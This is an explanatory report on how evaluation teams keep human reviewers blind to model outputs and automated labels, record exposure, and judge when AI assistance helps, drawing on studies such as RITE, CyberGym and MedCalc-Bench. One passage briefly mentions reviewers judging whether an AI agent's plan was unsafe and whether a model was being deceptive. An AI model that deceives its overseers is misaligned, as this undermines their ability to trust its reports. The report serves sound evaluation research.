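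A second annotator saw the full outputs but none of the earlier labels. Under a rule fixed in advance, any output on which the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree went to a third person, who also saw no labels. This adjudicator disagreed with the classifier on six of the 15 such outputs. The classifier's precision was 97.5% against the second annotator's labels alone, but 90% against the final labels.

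The difference affects the study's main result. The classifier flagged unrecognised tool requests in 80 of 100 outputs from the largest model tested. About 76 of those flags would be correct at 95% precision, and about 72 at 90%.

Wang and Sang decline to call their "gold" labels independent of the classifier, even though the adjudicator never saw the classifier's labels. They had used those labels to choose the 98 outputs, deliberately including many borderline cases. The classifier also affected which outputs the adjudicator examined, because when the two annotators agreed, the adjudicator examined the output only if the classifier disagreed with them. The 83 outputs on which the annotators and the classifier all agreed went into the gold set without further review, including any that all three had misread.

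### Sampling the agreements

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent must write an input that crashes a program through a known security flaw. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) audited every task to see whether its description, patch, and vulnerable and fixed program versions all concerned the same flaw. Unlike OpenAI's filter, the audit didn't use any agent's attempts, so those attempts couldn't affect which tasks it examined.

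A language model labelled each task in two separate rounds. The two labels matched for 1,400 tasks and differed for 107. Two experts independently re-audited each of the 107 tasks, and a third decided when the first two disagreed. In four cases, the final decision matched neither of the model's labels.

Ding and Wu also sampled 90 of the 1,400 agreements, because the same model given the same prompt can easily make the same mistake twice. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed such errors, which is the usual problem with discrepant analysis. Two reviewers examined each sampled agreement without seeing the model's labels.

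Ding and Wu deliberately sampled more heavily from the tasks the model had labelled faulty. For example, they sampled 25 of the 149 tasks in which the supposedly fixed program still seemed to contain a flaw matching the description, but only 40 of the 1,134 tasks in which the model found no fault. The review overturned two labels, both in the group of 149. In one case, the model had overlooked a later repair that was already in the fixed program. In the other, it had counted a flaw in a part of the program that the description didn't cover.

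Two errors in 90 is 2.2%, but that overstates the error rate among the agreements, because the sample contained far more than its share of the group with the errors. To correct for this, Ding and Wu multiplied the error rate in that group by the group's share of all agreements:

2/25 × 149/1,400 = 0.85%

That is about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400. Ding and Wu say this isn't an upper limit, because groups with no errors in the sample may still contain some. Under the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 40 tasks with no fault found, the limit is 7.5%, which would allow for about 85 mislabelled tasks in that group. The audit found 338 faulty tasks in total, so 85 more would raise that total by about a quarter.

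The count of two overturned labels may also understate how often the reviewers disagreed with the model. When a reviewer's label conflicted with the existing one, the task was examined again and the authors confirmed the final decision. The paper reports how many labels changed, but not how many the reviewers first contradicted.

A similar sample would have helped OpenAI. If its engineers had also reviewed 60 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and found none broken, then by the rule of three, probably at most about 5% of the unflagged tasks, or 22 of the 445, would be broken. This would have added about a fifth to the number of tasks to review. Mixing those 60 tasks, unmarked, into the same queue would also have shown how readily the engineers call a task broken when no filter has flagged it.

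## How are reviewers kept blind, and where does blinding fail?

To keep reviewers blind, an evaluator shows them only what the question requires and shuffles the items. The evaluator then collects each reviewer's labels separately, locks them, and computes agreement before the reviewers discuss their differences or see the hidden information. Even a careful procedure can still fail, because reviewers can recognize the source of some outputs, some know what the researchers hope to find, and people remember cases they have already seen.

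### Building the packet

Blinding is most secure when the reviewer's file doesn't contain the hidden information. If a spreadsheet has the model's name in a hidden column, or a web page loads the automated label and covers it with a grey box, blinding depends on reviewers not looking. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each item a random number and keeping the list that links numbers to models where reviewers can't open it. File names and document properties need checking too, because they often record which program made a file.

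What reviewers should see depends on the question they are answering. *ONE SUCCESS ISN'T RELIABILITY* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment in which AI agents handle business requests, such as refunds, from a customer simulated by a language model. To check whether the simulated customer had contradicted its brief or made up facts that could affect the task, two people reviewed 120 of its messages. For each message, they saw the customer's brief and the conversation up to that point. They didn't see the labels that two other models had assigned, which agent the customer was talking to, or any later messages. Later messages could have made an invented fact look more obvious than it was.

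Sorting items by model or score can also reveal much of the information withheld from reviewers, so Liu and colleagues randomised the order when people audited their automatic judges. Li and colleagues gave their two reviewers the same evidence in different orders, which also keeps both from reviewing the same items when tired.

Sometimes reviewers need to see the same material that the hidden label was based on. Liu and colleagues used rules to sort agents' failures into seven categories, such as wrong facts or an invalid file structure, and a language model agent helped where no rule applied. They then took 20 failures from each category and 20 that had matched no rule, and had people categorise these 160 without seeing the assigned categories. Two people labelled each failure separately, and a third settled any differences. The reviewers confirmed every assignment.

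That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the rules and the reviewers both used the text of each failed requirement. The reviewers couldn't judge the failure without it. If the requirement is a live formula, a rule and a person will probably both file the failure under structure. The reviewers also had independent evidence from the submitted files, but their agreement with the rules on the category's name partly reflects the shared wording.

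### Separate labels first, discussion afterwards

Reviewers usually need some practice, and they can discuss practice items as long as those labels are left out of the results. For Thinkingbox, two reviewers labelled 40 messages, then discussed their disagreements to clarify the written rules. Li and colleagues left those 40 messages out of the main sample. Liu and colleagues had all their raters score the same eight outputs and discuss the wording of the scoring guide, then discarded the scores.

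In the main Thinkingbox review, the two reviewers worked separately and agreed on 114 of 120 messages (95%, kappa 0.87). They then resolved the six disagreements together, still without seeing the machine labels. One reviewer changed two labels and the other changed four.

The published counts show that the two reviewers settled all six of their disagreements in favor of the models' labels. The sample contained 60 messages that the models had flagged as ungrounded (containing an unsupported or contradictory claim) and 60 that the models had passed. Both reviewers confirmed all 60 passes. They both initially confirmed 28 of the flags, and after discussion they confirmed 34.

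The reviewers couldn't see the flags, so deference to the flags can't explain this shift. It probably happened because the person who had spotted an unsupported claim could point to it, while a colleague who had found nothing wrong had nothing to point to. With only six cases, it could also be luck.

Evaluators should publish the labels from before and after discussion separately, as Li and colleagues did. They calculated the kappa of 0.87 from the original labels and scored the machine against the later ones. Even after six changes in the machine's favour, the reviewers rejected 26 of the 60 flags.

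### A staged reveal from start to finish

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, give an unusually complete account of a staged reveal. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents in online retail recover when a tool returns a plausible but wrong value. Each recorded run has two automated labels. "Result" is a language model's judgement of whether the final answer solved the user's task, and "Noticed" records whether the agent recognised that something was wrong and acted on it.

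The review went as follows:

1. The researchers drew 100 runs, ten from each of ten models. They assigned each run to three of six people recruited through a university forum. Six people can form 20 different groups of three, and each group received five runs, so no single pairing of people dominated the results.
2. The reviewers saw the task, the correct reference evidence, the full record of the run and the final answer. They answered two yes-or-no questions matching the automated labels. The researchers told them not to discuss individual cases.
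3. The interface locked the answers once a reviewer submitted them.
4. The interface then showed the two automated labels with the reasons for them, and the reviewer marked each one "agree", "disagree" or "unsure".

Agreement with the automated labels was higher after the reveal:

| | Result | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind majority matched the automated label | 76 of 100 (76%) | 87 of 100 (87%) |
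| Cohen's kappa for that comparison | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Responses marked "agree" after the reveal | 252 of 300 (84%) | 267 of 300 (89%) |

Zhang and colleagues treat only the blind comparison as their main evidence, because the automated reasons may have influenced the reviewers' later responses. They conclude from the later figures that reviewers found most of the automated labels acceptable after reading the reasons.

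The percentages before and after the reveal also count different things. The blind figures compare the machine with the majority of three reviewers on 100 runs, while the later figures count 300 individual responses. For "Result", the published counts give a range for individual blind agreement. All three reviewers gave the same answer on 80 runs and split two to one on the other 20. The machine matched the majority on 76 runs. If those 76 included all 20 splits, 56 × 3 + 20 × 2 = 208 of the 300 blind labels matched the machine's. If they included none of the splits, 76 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 248 did. Individual blind agreement was therefore between 69% and 83%, compared with 84% after the reveal.

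A similar calculation for "Noticed", using Fleiss' kappa to estimate the number of split votes, puts individual agreement at about 76% to 85% before the reveal and 89% after it. Individual agreement therefore rose on both labels, by somewhere between one and 15 points on the first and between about four and 13 on "Noticed". The team could give exact figures by publishing the individual blind labels.

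Even comparing the same 300 responses wouldn't isolate the machine's influence, because the question reviewers answered also changed, from whether the answer solved the task to whether the machine's verdict was acceptable.

The blind labels also show the direction of the disagreement. The human majority counted 89 of the 100 runs as solved, and the automated judge counted 69. In 22 of the 24 disagreements, people accepted an answer that the judge had rejected. A team with only the 84% figure would know that reviewers mostly went along with the judge, but not that the judge counted 20 fewer runs as solved than the human majority did.

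Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reviewers sometimes accepted answers that were broadly responsive but incomplete. Time pressure may have contributed by making some of their blind labels hasty. The recruitment notice described a task of about 50 minutes, and each person reviewed 50 runs. If the notice was accurate, they had about a minute per run to read the record, answer both questions and check both automated labels.

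Reviewers used the same packet to judge whether an answer was correct and whether the agent had noticed the error ("Noticed"). The reference evidence they needed for the first question also showed them which value the agent should have had. Knowing this could make them more likely to read an agent's vague remark about checking its data as a sign that it had noticed the error. An evaluator could avoid this by asking about "Noticed" first and showing the reference evidence only after locking that answer. Reviewers would then have to recognise the anomaly themselves, which may be too difficult without some explanation of the task.

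### When the reveal comes, and for whom

The timing of the reveal matters if reviewers have more cases to label. Suppose a reviewer locks a label on the first run, then reads the judge's strict reasons for rejecting that run. The reviewer's label on the second run is still blind, because the reviewer hasn't seen anything from the judge about it, but the reviewer now knows the judge's standard and may apply it. *RITE* doesn't make clear whether the reveal came after each run or after all 50. The 20-point gap in success rates suggests that the reviewers didn't adopt much of the judge's strictness either way.

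*PatientFlowSynth* avoided this problem by withholding the answers until both clinical reviewers had finished the first stage, so whoever finished first had none to pass on. In that stage, they labelled 24 edited patient charts according to whether the records supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or were insufficient. They agreed on 22 charts, with a kappa of 0.875. They then received a second packet with the detailed classification rules, the reference answers and one AI model's answer for each chart, and were asked to assess both answers.

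One reviewer matched the reference on 22 charts while blind and endorsed 22 reference answers after the reveal. That looks as if nothing had changed, but the published breakdown implies that the reviewer's position changed on three charts:

- On one chart that refuted a claim about a test result, the reviewer had disagreed with the reference and now endorsed it.
- On a chart that refuted a claim about a diagnosis, the reviewer had disagreed and was now uncertain.
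- On a chart that supported a claim about a diagnosis, the reviewer had given the reference answer and now rejected it.

The total stayed the same because the changes cancelled out, so a team that wants to know how much a reveal affected its reviewers has to compare the labels case by case. The reasons for the changes are unknown. The new rules could have prompted them as easily as the reference answers could, and the reviewers left every comment field blank, including 12 where the form required an explanation.

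In the second stage, both reviewers rejected the same five model answers, all of which contradicted the reference. Both had given the reference label on all five charts in the first stage, before seeing the reference, so the reveal doesn't explain their view of those cases. Without the first-stage labels, the rejections could have meant that the reviewers were following the reference.

### When the output gives itself away

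Even with the model's name removed, a reviewer who uses a particular chatbot every day may recognise its headings, recurring phrases or style of code comments. An evaluator can put all outputs into the same template and strip signatures, but can't rewrite the text without changing what is being reviewed.

Sometimes the quality of an output can tell a blinded reviewer which treatment produced it. In the Minerva-7B experiment reported in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, researchers planted a falsehood in a question and then tried to remove its influence inside the language model. Removing the direction that corresponded to the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases. Three comparison treatments, such as removing a random direction, never restored it.

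The two annotators weren't told which treatment had produced each answer. But an annotator who knew the hypothesis could have guessed that any correct answer came from the real treatment, and would almost always have been right. No way of preparing the materials could have prevented this, because the annotators had to read the answers to judge them. The risk of bias is greatest for partly correct answers, which an annotator who has guessed the treatment may grade a little more generously.

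The annotators agreed less on a five-level scale (a kappa of 0.54) than on two-way labels. Their agreement can't rule out bias from guessing the treatment, because two annotators who both guess it can agree more as a result. Using annotators who don't know the hypothesis would protect better against this bias, since they couldn't infer the treatment from a correct answer.

### Reviewers who already know too much

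Authors often review their own projects because they understand the material and are available. They also know which result would help the paper, and hiding the source of each output doesn't change that. For example, if the paper argues that an automatic judge is reliable, an author knows that strict labels may count against that claim, even without seeing the judge's labels.

Liu and colleagues excluded people who had worked on the tasks or judges from their audit of the judges. Authors and contributors did review the tasks, but nobody reviewed a task they had adapted. They passed 84 of the 96 tasks, flagged ten and rejected two, so they were willing to find fault with their colleagues' work. The two independent verdicts agreed on 92 tasks, but both reviewers belonged to the project, and outsiders might still have found more problems.

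Outside reviewers may lack expertise in the subject. The students and other university participants who reviewed runs for *RITE* had no obvious stake in the results, but they may have known little about online retail. An evaluator who can't find reviewers who are both independent and expert can at least use some independent reviewers and some experts, and report the two groups' labels separately. Readers can then see whether the authors consistently label the same items more favourably than the outsiders do.

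Memory can also undo blinding. A reviewer who relabels an item after the answer has been revealed may remember that answer, even if the new packet hides it. Distinctive cases are the easiest to remember, so a long gap between rounds may not be enough. Using new reviewers for the second round is safer.

Reviewers can also see the same material twice within one round. *PatientFlowSynth* took its 24 charts from 24 different patients, and Liu and colleagues included at most two outputs per task in their audit. *RITE* has 167 underlying cases, each in three versions, and all ten models attempted them. A random draw of 50 runs would include about seven pairs from the same case unless the researchers limited repeats, and Zhang and colleagues mention no such limit. If the automated judge's reasons appeared after each run, some reviewers may have read its view of a case before labelling another version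 of it.

### Telling every reviewer the same thing

Evaluators sometimes deliberately tell reviewers a fact about all the items. In a March 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, software maintainers reviewed patches (proposed code changes). METR hid who had written each patch but told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader.

Because this notice applies to the whole batch, it can't help reviewers tell one patch from another, but it can change how many they accept. Whether that distorts the results depends on the research question. Maintainers often see test results before deciding on a patch, so the notice may make a study more like their usual work.

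The notice can also change the comparison between authors if it affects what reviewers check. Imagine 100 patches by AI agents and 100 by people, all of which passed the grader. Some contain errors that the grader missed, and others work but are badly written:

| | AI patches | Human patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden errors | 20 | 5 | |
| Badly written | 30 | 10 | |
| Rejected by reviewers who check for both | 50 | 15 | 35 |
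| Rejected by reviewers who trust the grader | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Reviewers who trust the grader understate the gap between AI and human patches, even though they treat every patch the same way and don't know who wrote it. This is because they have stopped looking for a fault that is more common in the AI patches. Using the same notice for every patch can therefore still bias the comparison, since the notice may affect one group more than the other.

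A team can measure the effect by withholding the notice from a random half of the reviewers. The same test would work when a filter has flagged every item in a batch, as in the SWE-Bench Pro audit.

### Asking reviewers to guess

An evaluator can check whether blinding worked by asking reviewers to guess the hidden information. For patches, the question might be "Did a person or an AI agent write this?", with "don't know" as a third option. A simple score is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. If a reviewer guesses correctly on 60 of 100 patches, guesses wrongly on 20 and chooses "don't know" for 20, the score is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Random guessing gives a score near zero.

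The evaluator should calculate this score separately for each source. A reviewer who answers "AI agent" every time scores 1 on the AI patches and −1 on the human ones. The score on the AI patches alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely, although this reviewer can't tell the patches apart.

Reviewers can guess correctly who wrote a patch without the guess having affected their labels. If AI patches contain more errors, a reviewer who judges the code first and then writes "AI agent" beside every faulty patch will often be right. Asking reviewers to explain their guesses helps to distinguish this from recognizing the author by other clues. "The comments sound like a chatbot" points to a leak, while "it breaks on empty input" points to a fault that the reviewer was supposed to find.

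Poor guesses don't prove that the labels were unaffected, either. A reviewer may wrongly believe that all patches with long comments come from AI and mark them down. The guesses would be no better than chance, but the belief would still change the labels. Comparing the labels on patches the reviewer attributed to AI with the labels on other patches can show that guesses and labels are related, but not whether the belief caused the low marks or the low marks caused the belief. Only an experiment can settle that, for example by telling reviewers a randomly chosen author for each patch and checking whether the labels change with the stated author.

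If reviewers have to guess after every item, they will start looking for clues, but if they guess only at the end, they may have forgotten what they thought. One solution is to lock all the labels and then show reviewers a small sample of the items again.

Asking reviewers to guess the hidden information is a weaker test of blinding when that information is an automated verdict. Good reviewers and good automated judges often reach the same answer, so a reviewer can guess the verdict by assuming the machine agreed with them. In *RITE*, that strategy would have been right between 69% and 83% of the time for "Result" without any leak. An evaluator would have to look for guesses that are right more often than the reviewer and the machine agree, especially on items where the reviewer correctly predicts that the machine disagreed. Zhang and colleagues don't describe asking their reviewers for such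 guesses, and neither do the accounts of the reviews in Thinkingbox, *PatientFlowSynth* and the office-work benchmark.

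## When do reviewers judge better with the model's analysis in view?

Reviewers often judge better with a model's analysis in view if the model is usually right, or if it gives them evidence they can check. Most of the improvement is on items the model gets right. On items it gets wrong, reviewers who have seen its answer often do worse than they would alone, so their labels are less useful for finding the model's mistakes.

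### The case against strict blinding

Blinding keeps a model's analysis from influencing reviewers, but it doesn't make them good at the task. The blind annotators in the forecasting study barely agreed with one another. In a coding task, a tired engineer can easily overlook the one line of a hidden test that makes the task unfair. If a model has already found that line, hiding its analysis may leave the task with a wrong label.

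*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) compared marking the grammatical structure of Czech sentences from scratch with correcting the output of an accurate parser. Four annotators each worked both ways, on different texts. With no other aids, they got 95.0% of words right when they started from the parser's output and 94.5% from scratch, a difference within the margin of error. Kappa for the type of grammatical relation was 0.99 with the parser and 0.96 without it. Across all the set-ups, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

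Mikulová and colleagues say the parser's influence on the annotators can explain the higher agreement. This is the same anchoring Berzak and colleagues found in their grammar experiment, but here it did no measurable harm. The reference was also fairly well protected from the parser. Four people annotated each text, two from scratch and two by correcting the parser's output, and the project's guideline setters resolved the differences. A parser error that both correctors missed would still come up for review unless both of the others had made the same mistake. With only four annotators, though, the experiment could have missed a small loss of quality.

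*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a larger gain in legal work. A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. With an assistant that supplied citations, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The accuracy gain was 6.0% in relative terms, which implies a rise from about 88% to 94%.

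### When blind reviewers misread the question

Blind reviewers can also apply a different definition from the one the researchers intended. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examines how often AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents cite a document but actually answer from memory. The researchers changed a value in the documents, such as a date, and asked the question again. The automated label was "contextual" if the model gave the false value and "parametric", meaning from memory, if it gave the original.

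Three annotators judged 120 answers from one model without seeing the automated labels or which value was in dispute. Their majority matched the automated label on 96 of the 116 answers that had one. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automated label was "contextual" and the annotators chose "parametric". Abbas and colleagues attribute these disagreements to the blind format, arguing that people read a plainly false answer as the model's own error even when it repeats the document.

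The format may have contributed, but so did an unclear category. In 15 of those 18 cases, the model gave the document's false value with a warning that the document looked wrong. Such an answer draws on both the document and the model's memory, and Abbas and colleagues chose to count it as contextual. This choice greatly affects the results for this model, which gave 140 such answers. The published rate of answers from memory is 13% (56 of 420). Excluding those 140 answers would raise it to 20%, and counting them all as answers from memory would raise it to 47%. A written rule could have led the annotators to label these cases consistently without showing them any automated labels.

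An earlier blind round also revealed a serious fault in the automated labels. Annotators disagreed with them on 18 of 97 answers, and 15 of the disagreements had the same cause. The researchers had changed the dates in the body of each document but not in its title, so a model could read the original date from the title and the program would label the answer "parametric", meaning that it came from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. Annotators who had seen the "parametric" label first might well have accepted it, because the model had given the original date.

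### An automated audit with clinicians

MedCalc-Bench is a benchmark that asks models to calculate medical scores, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, from patient notes. Its original reference labels relied on GPT-4 to extract facts from the notes. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test labels in three phases:

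1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro examined each original label and how it had been derived, with access to web search. It did this five times per case, and the researchers counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. This produced 279 likely errors (26.6%).
2. In a separate process, Gemini calculated each score afresh from only the note and the question. It reached a stable answer in 887 cases. In 286 of them, the new answer was more than 5% away from the original or Gemini concluded that nobody could calculate the score from the note.
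3. Three physicians calculated 50 scores chosen from the cases with the largest disagreements, mostly without seeing either label. One physician handled each case. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in ten.

Some of the faults were easy to confirm once Gemini had flagged them. One original label used a patient's hemoglobin value as the albumin value, and another came from a script that counted parts of the coma score twice. Reviewers can check such faults without trusting the model, which is the strongest argument for showing them its analysis. But the analysis helps in this way only with faults the model has found, so reviewers still have to search for any it missed.

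A physician also checked seven of the flagged cases from the first phase and agreed with Gemini every time. This is weak evidence, because he chose the cases himself and read Gemini's critique before judging them. The 37 matches in the third phase are much better evidence, since most of the physicians' answers were blind.

They still don't establish how accurate the new labels are across the benchmark. The physicians reviewed only cases with large disagreements, not the roughly 600 in which the new and original labels agreed. The similar error rates in the first two phases (26.6% and 27.3%) provide only limited confirmation because both phases relied on Gemini. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss correlated failures.

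They also trained one copy of a small model on the original labels and another on the new ones. The copies scored 62.6% and 71.4% respectively, but both scores were measured against the new labels, which favors the copy trained on labels from the same process. The gap is good evidence that the choice of labels matters, but not that the new labels are right.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

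A model's analysis usually has several parts that a team could show or hide separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts help. Crowdworkers decided whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers assigned a different group of about 72 workers to each of ten conditions, including one with no assistance.

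The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them, and people working alone were right more often.

| What workers saw | Workers' accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Workers' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
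| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict only | Significantly higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Two full analyses arguing opposite sides | No significant change | No significant change |

The full analysis helped workers most when the AI was right and clearly hurt their judgments when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped less, but workers could still reach a different conclusion from the AI's. The quotations could be relevant and correct even when the AI's verdict was wrong.

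The difference between showing evidence and showing a verdict is a little less clear than it looks. When the AI fact-checker was wrong, seeing its verdict alone didn't significantly lower workers' accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell only when they saw the verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score. The fact-checker was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, too few to rule out a small harm from the quotations. Overall, workers with quotations were right 73.3% of the time, against a reported 69.3% for those without help. But the table's two figures for unassisted workers imply an overall rate of about 67%, so the gain could be four points or six.

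The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted workers from the same pool improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and workers who saw the full analysis, including its verdict and confidence, did worse than those with no help. Experienced engineers reviewing test items may therefore gain less from a model's evidence than new crowdworkers do. But Jain and colleagues didn't test experts, and a stronger model might find evidence that experts miss.

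### More accurate labels that catch fewer errors

In the adoption model, a machine's help could make labels more accurate and still leave them a poor check on that machine. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with real reviewers in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. A committee of three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer became the committee's label.

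In one condition, Gemini broke each task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table combines the published figures, with the first row worked out from the others:

| | Committee without help | Committee with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Items Gemini got right (63%) | 78% correct | 89% correct |
| Items Gemini got wrong (37%) | 36% correct | 22% correct |
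| All items | 62.5% correct | 64.5% correct |

The assisted labels were two points more accurate overall. But of the items Gemini got wrong, the unassisted committees labeled about 520 correctly and the assisted committees only about 315. Anyone using the assisted labels to look for Gemini's mistakes would find about 200 fewer than with the unassisted labels.

In another condition, people saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, each with a short explanation. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence, hoping that people would notice when its first choice was wrong. People's accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong still fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a set of questions about deception, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while another candidate was right. In those cases, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time.

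Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't establish that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these changes. The effect of assistance also varied widely between tasks. Both kinds raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. But Sonnet's candidates lowered it by 26 points on factual questions, where the assistant had no access to web search.

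A model can influence a reference label even when the people who made the original judgments were blind. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, first blind and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons in view. Some of the AI's scores were planted errors. The experts tended to agree less with these than with its sound scores, so they weren't accepting every score. On items without planted errors, their average distance from the reference fell from 0.87 points when blind to 0.73 with the AI's analysis in view.

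But the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's commentary. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against that reference and 0.85 against a consensus of the experts' blind scores. The reference may be better than the blind consensus, since the researcher could also weigh the experts' discussion. Or it may just be closer to the AI's scores, in which case some of the experts' apparent improvement is movement toward those scores. Dong and colleagues sensibly use the blind consensus as their main test of the AI judge.

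### Does help from a different model solve the problem?

A team could have one model assist the reviewers and use their labels to score a different model. This removes the most direct problem, since reviewers no longer see the answers they are supposed to check. This approach works well only if the two models make different mistakes.

In the data from Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and Gemini made many of their mistakes on the same items. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. The correlation between people's errors and either model's was lower, at 0.41. Some of this overlap must come from items that are hard for everyone, and two models can fail the same item with different wrong answers.

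The earlier example of three reviewers who adopt a machine's suggestion half the time can be extended to estimate the effect on scores. Suppose the assistant and the model under test are both right 70% of the time, and each reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to either model's:

| Source of help | Tested model's score (true accuracy 0.70) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
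| Different model, unrelated errors | 0.61 |
| Different model, error correlation 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Different model, error correlation 0.6 | 0.77 |
| The tested model itself | 0.87 |

With a correlation of 0.6, switching to a different assistant removes slightly more than half of the inflation. With a correlation of 0.3, the score is nearly right, but only because two distortions cancel. Some of the assistant's errors end up in the labels, where they count in the tested model's favor if it shares them and against it if it doesn't.

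Shared errors also distort comparisons between models. Two equally good models would score 0.77 and 0.61 if the first shared many of the assistant's errors and the second shared none. A model built by the same company as the assistant, or trained on similar data, might gain this advantage even if the reviewers never saw its output. A team can estimate how much a model's errors overlap with the assistant's by testing both on items whose answers were established independently of them, but it would need enough of these items to find a fair number of errors.

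### Which label for which job

Assisted labeling suits work in which the label is the end product, such as correcting a dataset or reviewing legal filings. The team should still have some items labeled blind, including items on which the reviewers and the model agree, to check whether the assistance helps. If the model's evidence is easy to separate from its verdict, showing reviewers only the evidence is safer.

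Blind labels suit any test of the model whose analysis reviewers would otherwise see, and they are safer for comparing that model with other models. If blind labels are noisy, the team can write clearer rules or add reviewers without showing anyone the model's answer.

A search for broken test items can use both blind and informed review. A model looks for possible faults, and reviewers judge the items without seeing what it found. They then read the model's evidence and record any change of mind as a separate label. The first label can be used to test the model, and the second to decide whether to repair the item.

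To measure how well people and a model work together, evaluators need labels that reviewers made with the model's analysis in view, because those are the team's output. They also need to compare those labels with a reference that neither the reviewers nor the assisting model helped make.

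## How is exposure recorded?

An evaluator records exposure by storing, with each label, what the reviewer had seen by the time they finalized it. A general statement that the review was blind is not enough, because the review may have been blind for most labels but not all.

### One record for each label

Suppose an engineer reviews 40 coding tasks in an interface with a button that shows the result of an automated pre-check. She presses the button before labeling three difficult tasks and labels the other 37 without pressing it. If the team records exposure only once per reviewer, it will count either the three exposed labels as blind or the 37 blind labels as exposed.

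Marking the three tasks as exposed doesn't work either, because a colleague may have labelled the same tasks without pressing the button. Even one reviewer can give both blind and exposed labels on the same item. If the interface shows the reference answer between two questions, the first label is blind and the second is exposed. Each record should therefore cover one reviewer's answer to one question about one item.

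The engineer's record for one of the three tasks might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Task 17, second version |
| Question and options | Is the task broken? Broken / sound / can't tell |
| Reviewer | R3 |
| Prior involvement with the item | None, according to the reviewer |
| Interface version | 1.4 |
| Shown at 10:02 | Request, hidden tests, reference solution |
| Shown at 10:09 | Pre-check result, opened by the reviewer: "Broken. Tests require a function name that the request never mentions." |
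| Label locked at 10:14 | Broken |
| Status | Exposed |
| Later change | 15:30, after discussion with R1: sound |

The status is based on the times in the log, which show that the engineer saw the pre-check result before she locked her label. She may have decided on her label at 10:05, but the log can't show that. Software can determine the status from the log, so nobody has to judge whether seeing the result affected her label.

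Some of the other fields are easy to overlook:

- The item's version matters because teams often repair tasks during a review. A label for the first version may be wrong for the second.
- The entry for what the reviewer saw should contain the text itself, or a link to a saved copy. "Pre-check shown" could mean a one-word verdict or a page of evidence, and Jain and colleagues found that these affect reviewers differently.
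- The interface version matters because layout can change labels. In Schroeder's experiment, unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common when the form already had its labels highlighted.
- Prior involvement covers anything the reviewer did with the item before this review, such as writing its tests or labelling an earlier version. The current interface has no log of that.

### Ten revealed answers in *GEB-Bench*

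The human review in *GEB-Bench* shows how hard exposed labels are to interpret when some of these fields are missing. Each of the benchmark's 405 items is a scene, story, diagram or mathematical statement built to express one of 25 abstract patterns, such as recursion or symmetry, and that pattern is the item's intended label. People reviewed 125 of the items through a web page, with one submission per item. A single submission can't show how far reviewers agree with one another, so "agreement" here means agreement with the intended label.

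The page showed the models' predictions throughout, so none of the 125 labels is blind. In ten cases the reviewer had also seen the intended label before submitting. The paper gives percentages, from which the counts follow:

| What the reviewer had seen | Submissions | Reviewer chose only the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Models' predictions | 115 (92.0%) | 99 (86.1%) |
| Models' predictions and the intended label | 10 (8.0%) | 6 (60.0%) |

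Agreement may have been lower after reviewers saw the intended answer because of which items they looked up, rather than because seeing the answer made them less likely to give it. The paper doesn't describe any random choice of which answers to reveal, and reviewers may have looked mainly when they were stuck. If they would have chosen the intended label on only three of those ten items without seeing it, then seeing it would have doubled agreement from 30% to 60%, still well below 86.1%.

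Some items were harder than others. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, reviewed the scenes, stories and diagrams without seeing the intended labels or the other models' predictions. It chose only the intended label for 82% of the stories but 39% of the scenes, and it often found several labels plausible for a scene. Lower agreement on the ten revealed items would be unsurprising if most were scenes, but the paper doesn't break them down by type.

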